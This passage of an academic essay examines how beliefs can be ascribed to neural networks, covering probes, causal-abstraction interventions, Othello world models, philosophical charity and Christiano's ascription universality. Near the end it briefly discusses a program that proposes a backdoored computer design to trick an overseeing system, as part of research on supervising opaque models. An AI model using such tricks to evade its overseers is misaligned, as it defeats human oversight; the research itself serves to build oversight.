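In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that a representation could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief. It could instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, a state in which someone treats a claim as a good enough basis for action whether or not they believe it. A builder who is fairly sure that an old beam is sound may still accept that it isn't when deciding how to support a bedroom floor, though she might use the same beam for a garden shed.

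A builder who accepts a claim acts on it and has to fit it with her other plans, as she would if she believed it. The difference appears only when circumstances change, because what someone accepts varies with the stakes, whereas beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across situations. To find out which state the builder is in, one would vary the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and then do the reverse. Training a probe on sentences labelled "true" and "false" involves no such comparison. Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about people whose beliefs are fragmented, meaning they believe one thing in one context and something else in another.

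They conclude that researchers should begin with behaviour in a wide range of realistic contexts and use internal methods to support what they find. They compare this to an argument in neuroscience that nobody can understand a brain without studying the animal's behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues' results fit the objection well, because a model that treats claims about chakras as true for one conversation, but still answers science questions correctly, could be accepting the claims for the sake of the conversation.

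Behaviour is also limited as evidence of belief. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) assessed models' beliefs only from their answers. They asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings, and counted a model as coherent if it said yes to the last question after saying yes to the other two. A program that says yes to everything would count as perfectly coherent, although they also measured accuracy. They acknowledge that question answering gives only a narrow view of a model's beliefs. A model playing Darwin would also answer many questions about the aether as a believer would.

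Friedman and Duede can reply that the Darwin experiment supports them, because a challenge and some follow-up questions were enough to show that the model's commitment was shallow. But the experiment doesn't show that behaviour is enough. Deeper character training made models defend their claims about as often as training on harmful advice did, and only the probe scores showed that training on harmful advice had changed the model's representation of truth much more. Probes can also miss what behaviour reveals, since their readings barely changed for some kinds of claim that the malicious models readily defended.

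The objection is strongest against probes trained and tested only on lists of isolated sentences. Researchers could also record activations while varying the stakes, as Smolin and Wilder did when they asked models for decisions about the same patient at different costs of error. If the model's decision changed with the stakes but the probe's reading did not, that would count in favour of belief. If the reading changed too, acceptance would be the better description. The behavioural contrast has to come first, as Friedman and Duede say, but the reading would add evidence that the decisions alone don't provide, as long as those decisions depend on the state the probe reads.

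## Testing a higher-level description by intervention

Researchers have to change the state a probe reads, and see whether the network's decisions change, to find out whether those decisions depend on it. A probe can't show this by itself because it may find information the network never uses, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). For example, a program might add three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, by keeping each in its own memory cell until a final step adds all three. A linear probe with weights of 1 on the first two cells and 0 on the third will add *a* and *b* itself and report the sum without error, although the program never computes it.

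In an intervention, a researcher sets part of a computation to a chosen value and lets the rest run as usual. This makes some counterfactuals about programs testable. Nobody can make 113327 composite, but a researcher can overwrite the memory cell where a program stores the result of its divisibility test and see whether the program then prints 0.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose a neural network outputs the sum of *a*, *b* and *c*. It might compute (*a* + *b*) + *c* or *a* + (*b* + *c*). Both give the same total for every input, so checking its outputs can't show which one it computes.

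Geiger and colleagues use what they call an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input and records the activations at some location, then runs it on a second input and replaces the activations there with the recorded ones. Suppose the first input is 4, 5, 7 and the second is 1, 2, 3, which would normally give 6. If the location holds *a* + *b*, the swap changes 3 to 9, the network adds *c*, which is 3, and the output is 12. If the location holds *b* + *c*, the swap changes 5 to 12, the network adds *a*, which is 1, and the output is 13.

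| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| *c* alone | 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 |
| *a* + *b* | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| *a* + *c* | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| The whole sum | 16 |

If we replaced 4, 5, 7 with 4, 5, 6, the numbers Geiger and colleagues use to illustrate the method, the output would be 12 under both hypotheses. Even with 4, 5, 7, an output of 13 doesn't show whether the location holds *b* + *c* or *a* + *c*. Researchers therefore repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the output the hypothesis predicts.

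A hypothesis can fail this test. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge how pairs of sentences are logically related. One, based on the language model BERT, was right 88 per cent of the time, and by using swaps they found that it partly followed a step-by-step logical procedure. The other was right 46 per cent of the time, and they found no such structure. A hypothesis can also be partly right. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates this problem with the language model GPT-2 small, comparing hypotheses about what each layer holds while the model adds three numbers. A layer might hold the separate numbers, the sum of some pair, or the total.

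### The definition of causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition. Let *L* be a low-level system, such as a network, and *H* a high-level one, such as an algorithm. One mapping, τ, takes states of *L* to states of *H*. Another, ω, takes interventions on *L* to interventions on *H*. The two descriptions fit together if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

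τ(*L* run under *i*) = *H* run under ω(*i*).

In the example, both sides give 12. The left side means overwriting the activations, letting the network finish, and translating the result into numbers. The right side means translating the overwriting into "set *a* + *b* to 9" and letting the algorithm finish.

For *H* to be a constructive abstraction of *L*, each variable in *H* must also have its own group of variables in *L*, and no two groups may overlap. *L* can have other variables that correspond to nothing in *H*. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in *L* each high-level variable is. To identify the state that is a certain belief, an interpreter also needs the grouping.

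In most networks no single neuron holds a quantity like *a* + *b*, because networks spread information over many neurons. Researchers therefore use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap one coordinate and convert back. They usually train the map until the swaps have the effects that the hypothesis predicts. Because the map is trained to make the hypothesis pass this test, the strength of the evidence depends on how many other hypotheses would also have passed.

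### An Othello board in two vocabularies

The best-known interventions on something like a belief date from 2022 and 2023. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to continue lists of moves from 20 million random games, without giving it the board or the rules. Its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the rate was still 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

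Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes were wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, so they concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

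Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the disc labels, replacing black and white with "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. The accuracy of linear probes on the same network rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

Describing discs as black or white is equivalent to describing them as "mine" or "yours" for anyone who knows whose turn it is, since "mine" means black on odd turns and white on even ones. But a linear probe can't convert one description into the other, because a disc is black if it is mine on an odd turn or yours on an even turn, and no weighted sum of "mine" and "odd" gives the right answer in all four cases. An interpreter who used only linear probes and looked only for black and white would have concluded that the network had no clear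 representation of the board.

Li and colleagues also changed the activations until their probe's output showed one disc in a different colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves left out, fell from an average of 2.68 without the change to 0.12 with it. On altered boards that no legal game could reach, they fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a non-linear probe may compute the board itself instead of finding it, as the probe in the adding program does, but the linear result makes that much less likely here.

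Later work leaves more doubt about what the network believes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained an Othello network further to output the whole board. It often produced a board that was wrong but allowed the same next moves, as though it kept only "enough of" the board to determine those moves. The interventions can't rule this out, because they measured only which moves the network predicted to be legal. The probes recovered nearly every square, which is evidence that the network represents the whole board. But Nanda and colleagues had found that from about halfway through a game, the network often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probe could read the full board. Late in a game it may partly rely on a shortcut, although editing the board still changed its predictions.

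In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. The same sequence of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The network represented the board in much the same way for both games, since the directions in its activations that changed a disc in one worked nearly as well in the other. A small circuit in the middle layers carried a separate signal about which rules applied. Before any move had revealed the game, 48 per cent of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one game went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit one way raised this share to 68 per cent, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 1 per cent. An interpreter could reasonably attribute to the network a credence of about a half that the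 ordinary rules apply, and beliefs about the discs that depend on which rules apply.

### Two hypotheses that both pass

Interventions can rule out many descriptions of a system and still leave several. For example, the program that keeps *a*, *b* and *c* in separate cells has a state that we can also describe by *a* + *b*, *a* − *b* and *c*. If we run the program on 1, 2, 3 and replace only *a* + *b* with its value from the run on 4, 5, 7, then *a* + *b* becomes 9, *a* − *b* stays at −1 and *c* stays at 3. The cells must therefore hold 4, 5 and 3, and the program outputs 12, as the first hypothesis predicts.

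The values *b* + *c*, *b* − *c* and *a* describe the state equally well. Swapping in *b* + *c* sets it to 12 and leaves *b* − *c* at −1 and *a* at 1. The cells then hold 1, 5.5 and 6.5, and the output is 13, as the second hypothesis predicts. Both descriptions pass for every pair of inputs, although the program adds all three numbers in one step. Fractional values such as 5.5 are no reason to prefer the first description, because it also produces fractions for some inputs.

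Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call a reversible change of variables like this a translation, and note that a translated description always gives the same effects of interventions as the original. Testing interventions therefore doesn't settle which mappings to allow. Chalmers faced a similar problem when he tried to define implementation so that a rock would not implement every automaton.

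Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the descriptions that fit networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for each input whether it is 1 while the other is 0. An interpreter who attributes the first method to the network, unlike one who attributes the second, has to say that the network registers at some point that at least one input is 1.

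They first searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of two XOR algorithms. They found 159 such mappings that correctly predicted the result of every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is deleted. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings. This second search used no interchange interventions and checked only that the activations were consistent with the gates, so the 159 mappings are better evidence that intervention doesn't single out one description.

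Larger networks had more descriptions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 in the one that began with circuits. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one description in the first search, and none did in the second. Networks trained to compute more functions at once had fewer descriptions, up to about four functions, so other networks that do many things with the same neurons may also have fewer. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks are very different from language models. But they also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that worked in its last few layers.

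### What happens when the mapping can be anything

Researchers usually restrict alignment maps to linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction like this, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The proof assumes that each layer preserves all the information in the input, that for each possible output some state of the layer would produce it, and that the network has enough neurons for the algorithm's steps. Roughly, a complex enough map can then recover what it needs about both inputs from the activations, work out what the algorithm would output after the swap, and put the layer into a state that leads to that output. The algorithm's computation then happens in the map, just as the chess computation happens in choosing the labels when someone interprets a waterfall as playing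 chess.

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some on Pythia, a family of small language models. In their task, the model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the correct output is "Juana". They tested an algorithm that first works out the order of the names and then picks one. With a non-linear map, the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights. It could also match the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model that could do the task.

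This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. There is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. A non-linear map might capture that information, but it might also make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't, and nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

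### Three replies

One reply is to restrict the mapping anyway. That rules out the results on random networks, but the adding program passes both tests with linear maps, and with suitable scaling the changes of coordinates it needs are only rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a more serious problem with linear maps. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, with one direction in its activations controlling the verb. They then add a neuron that is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman and has no effect on anything. The model never uses gender to choose the verb.

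An alignment map can pick out a direction halfway between the gender neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Suppose two sentences have singular subjects, one a man and the other a woman. In the model's state for the first sentence, we replace the value along this diagonal with the value from the second. The two states differ by 2 on the gender neuron, so the replacement shifts the first state by 1 on the gender neuron and by 1 in the direction that controls the verb, which can be enough to change "is" to "are". It then looks as though the model chooses a plural verb for women. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature, and training alignment maps has revealed them in real models, both for agreement between words and for adding two-digit numbers.

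Suppose an investigator suspects that a model that screens job candidates acts on beliefs about race. The model's activations may well contain one direction that separates candidates by race and another that controls the recommendation. If a trained map combines the two, swapping activations through that map will make beliefs about race appear to drive the recommendation even if they don't. The investigator would do better to find the direction that tracks race first, without using the recommendations, and then test whether changing that direction alone has any effect.

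A second reply is to require more than one kind of evidence. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. They discuss a framework by Vilas and colleagues in which an explanation has to pass several complementary tests. One particularly useful test is whether a mapping works on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their non-linear map on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low. But this test can't be used to choose between the adding program's two descriptions, because both work on every input. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network.

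The third reply is to count equivalent interpretations as one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without having to identify it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether the network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. The score is near 1 if this comparison can't distinguish the two networks and 0 if it always can.

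They tested this on six hand-written procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each procedure. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. Pairs of networks that used the same procedure got high scores. Pairs that used different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The method also grouped language models as earlier studies of their circuits would suggest. On a task like the one with Juana and Kristi, pairs within the GPT-2 family and pairs within the Pythia family averaged 0.73 or more, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13.

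Treating equivalent interpretations as one reduces the number of rivals only by removing duplicates. On this definition, two algorithms that both fit one XOR network are equivalent only if they also fit all the same other networks. Whether two interpretations are equivalent also depends on which mappings are allowed. A network that tracks "mine" and "yours" also tracks black and white if the mapping can take into account whose turn it is, but it may not if the mapping must be linear.

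### Which beliefs survive the swaps?

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, what a state represents depends partly on its causes and effects, and therefore on which algorithm the system implements. If the rules for mappings are too lax, an interpreter will find too many algorithms and so too many representations. Someone who ascribes beliefs to the adding program could say it believes that *a* + *b* is 3, or that *b* + *c* is 5. Both beliefs would be true, so the principle of charity gives no reason to prefer either. A cautious interpreter could ascribe only the beliefs common to both descriptions, which here are those about the inputs and the total.

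The choice of words matters less in the Othello network. On an odd turn, "this disc is black" and "this disc is mine" are true in the same positions, so two interpreters who prefer different words will agree about when the network is mistaken. They can also agree that changing the network's state changes its moves. A more substantial disagreement is whether the network has beliefs about discs that don't affect the next move. Interventions could help settle this if researchers measured something other than legal moves.

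No intervention can distinguish interpretations that differ only in how they label the same states, such as the uniform and cautious readings of the coin counter. The ordinary and mirror-image readings of a thermostat also predict the same result for every possible change inside the device. But they differ on whether the thermostat is usually right about the room, which an interpreter can check only by comparing its states with the temperature.

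## Whether ascribed beliefs can be accurate about the world

An interpreter can check whether a thermostat is usually right about the room by putting a thermometer next to it and recording both for a week. On the ordinary reading, one of the thermostat's states is the belief that the room is too cold, and the recordings will probably show that this belief is nearly always true. If the interpreter instead reads that state as the belief that the room is too hot, the same recordings will show it to be nearly always false. Most people would prefer the ordinary reading for this reason, but someone who chooses a reading because it makes the thermostat right can't then claim to have discovered that the thermostat is right.

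If a system's beliefs are true only because an interpreter picked true ones, their accuracy won't extend to questions the interpreter can't answer. This hardly matters for a thermostat, since anyone can check the temperature. It matters more for a forecasting program or a language model, because people want to know what it believes partly so that they can rely on it when they don't know the answer themselves.

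### Davidson's charity and Lewis's

Donald Davidson made the principle of charity central to his account of how people understand one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes his example of an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter knows neither what the speaker believes nor what the speaker's sentences mean, and needs each to work out the other. Davidson's solution was for the interpreter to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, as far as the interpreter can judge. If the speaker makes the same sounds whenever a rabbit is nearby, the interpreter supposes that the sounds are about rabbits, and revises this guess as more evidence comes in.

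Under Davidson's principle, the interpreter should treat the speaker's beliefs as fitting together rationally and, in the most basic cases, take a belief to be about whatever causes it. The second requirement would rule out the mirror-image thermostat, because cold air causes the state in question. Davidson would not have applied the principle to thermostats, since he denied that anything without a language has beliefs.

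In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for Karl's evidence and training than to ascribe our own beliefs to him as far as possible. On his view, we should not ascribe to Karl beliefs he has had no reason to adopt, and we should ascribe to him the errors we would have made in his position. A single inductive method, meaning a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we ascribe to him. The match is only rough because training can change the method itself. Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisations, for example.

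The simulated Alice put the key in a drawer and did not see Bob take it, so she falsely believes it is still there. On the crude version, this false belief counts against the interpretation, and an interpreter accepts it only because her walk to the drawer would otherwise make no sense. On Lewis's version, the interpreter should expect her to have the false belief. The interpreter should likewise expect one from a language model that finished training before the 2022 World Cup and outputs that France are the champions, since anyone whose only evidence was its training data would believe the same.

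Lewis anticipated the complaint that what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion. He agreed, and asked whether it would be better to go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair answer, but it means the interpreter's own mistakes count as truths. If everyone who studies language models shares a misconception, they will judge a model that avoids it to be mistaken.

### Does charity guarantee accuracy?

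Davidson argued that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. Lecture notes from Ankara University divide his argument into two stages. The first concerns only the method of interpretation. An interpreter must take the most basic beliefs to be about their causes, and must therefore interpret beliefs as mostly true. In the second stage, Davidson argued that beliefs must be the way an interpreter has to understand them, so most of them really are true. He concluded that "belief is in its nature veridical".

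The interpreter and the speaker might agree because they are wrong about the same things. Davidson at one time answered this objection by imagining an omniscient interpreter, whose beliefs are all true and who would also have to find wide agreement with the speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later regretted the example, and it disappears from his later work. McGinn objects to Davidson's view in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, arguing that if interpretation were charitable by its nature, nobody could even raise the traditional sceptical doubts about whether there is an external world or whether other people have minds. McGinn considers that absurd, since people do raise them.

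Even if Davidson was right that most of a believer's beliefs must be true, we could conclude little about any particular belief. Suppose 95 per cent of a language model's beliefs are true, but most of them resemble the belief that Paris is in France. Its beliefs about which new drugs will work could all be false without noticeably changing that figure. Because people don't choose their questions at random, the beliefs they ask about could be false much more than 5 per cent of the time. Davidson also accepted that an interpreter may have to withdraw any particular ascription, even if the general principle holds.

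Lewis's version doesn't guarantee that ascribed beliefs are accurate. If Karl's evidence is misleading enough, the best interpretation of him will ascribe many false beliefs to him. The accuracy of his beliefs depends on how good his evidence and method are, which we have to investigate.

### Room for error

An interpreter can make any system's beliefs always true by carefully choosing which beliefs to ascribe to it. For example, one could say that a thermostat in its "too cold" state believes only that the room is in some condition that puts thermostats like this one into that state. This belief would be true even in a cold draught or with a broken sensor, so nobody could learn anything about the temperature from it.

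Harding (2023) rules out ascriptions like this in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. On her account, a network's activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, the network uses that information for its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it. She includes the third condition because people want to explain failures as well as successes. In Harding's invented example, the language model BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This could explain the error only if BERT represents parts of speech and got this one wrong.

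Misrepresenting a property is different from not representing it. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, BERT could not misrepresent the part of speech of "waltzes". In a case of misrepresentation, the activations distinguish nouns from verbs in general, but the later layers treat the noun "waltzes" as a verb.

In Harding's proposed test for misrepresentation, a researcher changes BERT's activations for "waltzes" so that probes read them as closer to "noun", leaves the probes' readings of every other property unchanged, and runs the rest of the network. If BERT now accepts the sentence, the original activations misrepresented the word. The change has to show up on every accurate probe that might plausibly reflect how the later layers use the activations, because nobody knows which of those probes, if any, matches what the network does. Harding accepts that real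 experiments can only approximate this. But the test doesn't let the interpreter decide whether the network was right, because "waltzes" is a noun in that sentence however anyone interprets BERT.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so researchers need not use the possibility of error to recognise a representation. One could accept this and still require the possibility of error for beliefs, because a state can't be credited with accuracy unless it could have been wrong, even if researchers may be able to identify the state without asking that first.

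A state can fail to match the world without being in error. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant, whereas a false belief that one is the chef is defective. They hold that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. Carrying information is not enough, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife but the snow has no beliefs.

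They argue that a model trained only to predict text may fail this requirement. The function of its internal states is to help it predict text, and a simple but false picture of the world might do that better than a true one. Such a picture would still serve its function despite being false. If people then train the model further by rewarding truthful answers, representing the world accurately can become part of that function, and the states can become beliefs. This last step is the weak point because people who rate answers reward what they think is true. By the same reasoning, one could say that the function of the states is to win approval.

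### Scoring the coin counter

The machine that counts heads and tails shows how much an accuracy score can depend on the interpreter. After three heads and one tail, the expected chance of heads is 0.667 on the uniform reading of its state, 0.571 on the cautious reading and 0.7 on the two-coin reading. Each reading's squared error is the squared difference between its expected chance and the coin's true rate of heads.

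| True rate of heads | Uniform reading | Cautious reading | Two-coin reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0044 | 0.0008 | 0.0100 |
| 0.7 | 0.0011 | 0.0165 | 0 |

If the true rate is 0.6, the machine is more accurate on the cautious reading than on the uniform one, but if it is 0.7, the machine is less accurate on the cautious reading. The two readings are equally accurate at about 0.619, halfway between their expectations. The machine is the same in every case, so its accuracy depends on the interpretation as well as on the coin. It can also be hard to find out whether the true rate is above or below 0.619. If it is 0.6, someone would need about 2,600 tosses to be reasonably confident that it is below 0.619.

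The zero in the table is misleading. On the two-coin reading, the machine is certain that the coin lands heads either 75 or 25 per cent of the time. When the true rate is 70 per cent, both possibilities are false, but their average, weighted by the machine's credences, happens to give the right forecast. An interpreter therefore has to decide whether to score the machine's forecast of the next toss or its beliefs about the coin.

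The ranking of the two readings can also change if we score the machine over every possible result of four tosses, instead of just three heads and one tail. The uniform reading then has an average squared error of 1/36, or about 0.0278, whatever the true rate. The cautious reading averages 0.0100 when the rate is 0.6 and 0.0247 when it is 0.7, so it is now more accurate at both rates. It is less accurate only if the rate is above about 0.715 or below about 0.285.

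An interpreter who knows that the rate is 0.6 could give a more accurate reading than any of these by saying that the machine starts from Beta(6000, 4000), as though it had already seen thousands of tosses. After three heads and one tail, it would expect heads with probability 0.60006. This reading passes Virgo and colleagues' consistency test as easily as the others, but its accuracy comes from the interpreter, and the machine would seem just as accurate if it had never counted a toss. The difference shows if the machine is given a new coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time and the count starts again. The uniform reading then reaches about 0.304 after 100 typical tosses, while the Beta(6000, 4000) reading is still at 0.45 after 10,000.

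A reading can also pass the consistency test while the beliefs it ascribes are wrong about how the inputs arise. All three readings ascribe to the machine the belief that each toss is independent of the last. If the inputs actually alternate between heads and tails, that belief is false, and no run of inputs will change it. Virgo and colleagues contrast their approach with the free energy principle, under which a system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about its surroundings, derived partly from how those surroundings actually behave. They suggest that an important idea behind the principle may be that the best interpretation is the one whose model is closest to the true environment. This would be a mathematical form of charity, and it would favour Beta(6000, 4000).

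### When one forecaster makes another redundant

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano avoids choosing an interpretation of a program, because he wanted a question-answering system that knows at least as much as the program under any interpretation. People could then use the system to supervise a program they don't understand, without first deciding what the program believes.

Christiano didn't mind if interpreters added arbitrary beliefs, because only the work a program does gives us reason to expect its beliefs to be true. The discussion under his post includes the example of a theorem prover that searches for proofs at random. An interpreter can say that the prover has opinions about beauty, but only its beliefs about theorems it has proved are worth taking seriously.

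Christiano needed to define what it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another. He said he had no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief, so he compared the beliefs directly. The simplest definition, that the better-informed set is more accurate about everything, is impossible to satisfy because even learning something true makes people less accurate about some things. For example, a forecaster who learns that the air pressure is falling will sensibly raise her credence in rain, which makes her less accurate when it stays dry.

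He therefore defined the relation from the point of view of an observer. The beliefs E1 dominate the beliefs E2 if

E[*X* | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[*X*] | Φ(E1, E2)]

for every quantity *X* and every suitable property Φ. Here *X* is anything with a limited range of values, such as a quantity that is 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. E1 and E2 are like two endless tables that list an expected value for every quantity, and E1[*X*] is the entry for *X* in the first table. E, without a number, is the observer's own expectation. The upright bar means "given that", and Φ(E1, E2) is some fact about the two tables, such as that the first gives rain a probability of about 0.3 and the second about 0.6. The equation requires that, whatever the observer learns about the tables, what she expects of *X* is the same as what she expects the first table to give for *X*. She never has a reason to use the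 second table to correct the first.

A suitable property must be simple to define and "open", meaning that whenever it holds, someone could confirm it by checking finitely many entries to limited precision. "About 0.3" can be open in this sense, unlike "exactly 0.3". Christiano included a restriction of this kind because paradoxes can arise when *X* depends on the beliefs, for example if *X* is 1 exactly when E1 expects it to be below a half. He wasn't sure he had found exactly the right condition.

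Suppose that the chance of rain depends on a barometer and a satellite picture, and that the observer considers these four combinations equally likely.

| Barometer | Satellite picture | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Cloud | 0.9 |
| Low | Clear | 0.3 |
| High | Cloud | 0.5 |
| High | Clear | 0.1 |

Maya sees both instruments. Tom sees only the barometer, so he forecasts 0.6 when it is low and 0.3 when it is high. If the observer learns that Maya says 0.3 and Tom says 0.6, the observer can tell that the barometer is low and the sky is clear, and agrees with Maya that the probability of rain is 0.3. If the observer learns only that Tom says 0.6, the observer gives rain a probability of 0.6. Maya is then equally likely to be saying 0.9 or 0.3, which also averages 0.6. The equation holds in both cases, and Maya's beliefs about the rain dominate Tom's. Tom's do not dominate Maya's, because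 the observer no longer agrees with his 0.6 after learning that Maya says 0.3.

One forecaster can be more accurate than another without dominating him. Ruth sees only the satellite picture, and gives rain a probability of 0.7 when it shows cloud and 0.2 when it shows a clear sky. Her average squared error is 0.185, compared with 0.225 for Tom. But when Ruth says 0.7 and Tom says 0.6, the observer can work out that there is cloud and the barometer is low, and so gives rain a probability of 0.9. Ruth does not dominate Tom, because he knows something useful that she doesn't.

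Dominance also depends on how a system arrives at its beliefs. Suppose one program checks 113327 for divisors and reports that it is prime, while another prints the same answer because somebody typed it in as a guess. An observer who has not checked the number can trust the first program but not the second.

### Covering every reasonable reading

Christiano ascribes beliefs to the question-answering system, *A*, by asking it questions. *A* "epistemically dominates" a program *C* if the beliefs *A* states dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure would ascribe to *C*. No fixed system can do this for all programs, since some programs will always be more sophisticated than it is. Christiano therefore considers a family of systems in which *A*[*C*] is the version matched to *C*, and is ideally only slightly more powerful than *C*. The family is ascription universal if *A*[*C*] epistemically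 dominates *C* for every program *C*.

One candidate is a debate between two perfect debaters with a human judge. The debate runs longer when *C* is more complex. In a more practical version, people train the debaters jointly with the neural network being debated, and the debaters can examine its weights and activations.

The definition covers all reasonable procedures because *C* might use something that only one of them finds. For example, one interpreter sees the chess program as trying to win, and another sees it as trying to look human. A system that dominates only the first set of beliefs will predict whether a queen sacrifice works, but it may be unable to predict whether a human would play it. If the system dominates both sets, nobody has to decide which interpretation is right. Christiano also expected the crazier interpretations to be easier to compete with.

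The coin counter is an easy case because the uniform, cautious and two-coin readings all calculate their numbers from the same two counts. An observer who knows the counts and how each reading works learns nothing more about the coin from the numbers. A system that knows the counts, and whatever else the observer knows about coins, therefore dominates all three. The Beta(6000, 4000) reading also gives her no information about the coin if she thinks somebody made up those figures. If she suspects that the interpreter secretly measured the coin, the figures would give her new information, but the procedure itself would then be supplying that information and would not count as reasonable.

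In the discussion under the post, a reader asked how a program might "trick" the system. Christiano described a program that proposes a computer design with a backdoor that an attacker could use to take over the computer. If the backdoor would work, *A*[*C*] will know about it. This is guaranteed only from the observer's point of view, since the program could still succeed by luck if it relied on an assumption that *A* considers silly but that turns out to be true. A search through a great many programs might find a lucky one, so Christiano proposed applying the definition to the entire search.

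### The forecaster that fills in a table

Some programs are fairly easy to dominate. Suppose *C* makes deductions from a list of axioms, one of which is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. *A* can follow the deductions and see that the axioms would have predicted what happened in the past. This makes the axioms more probable, and *A* can then use them to reach the same new conclusions as *C*.

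The hard case is the stock-market forecaster that chooses the table with the largest log determinant. A small table shows what this forecaster does. Let *p* be its credence that the market will rise and *q* its credence that the central bank will cut interest rates, and suppose it takes for granted that a cut would make the market rise. The third row and column stand for a proposition that is certainly true.

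| | Market rises | Rate cut | Certain truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Market rises** | *p* | *q* | *p* |
| **Rate cut** | *q* | *q* | *q* |
| **Certain truth** | *p* | *q* | 1 |

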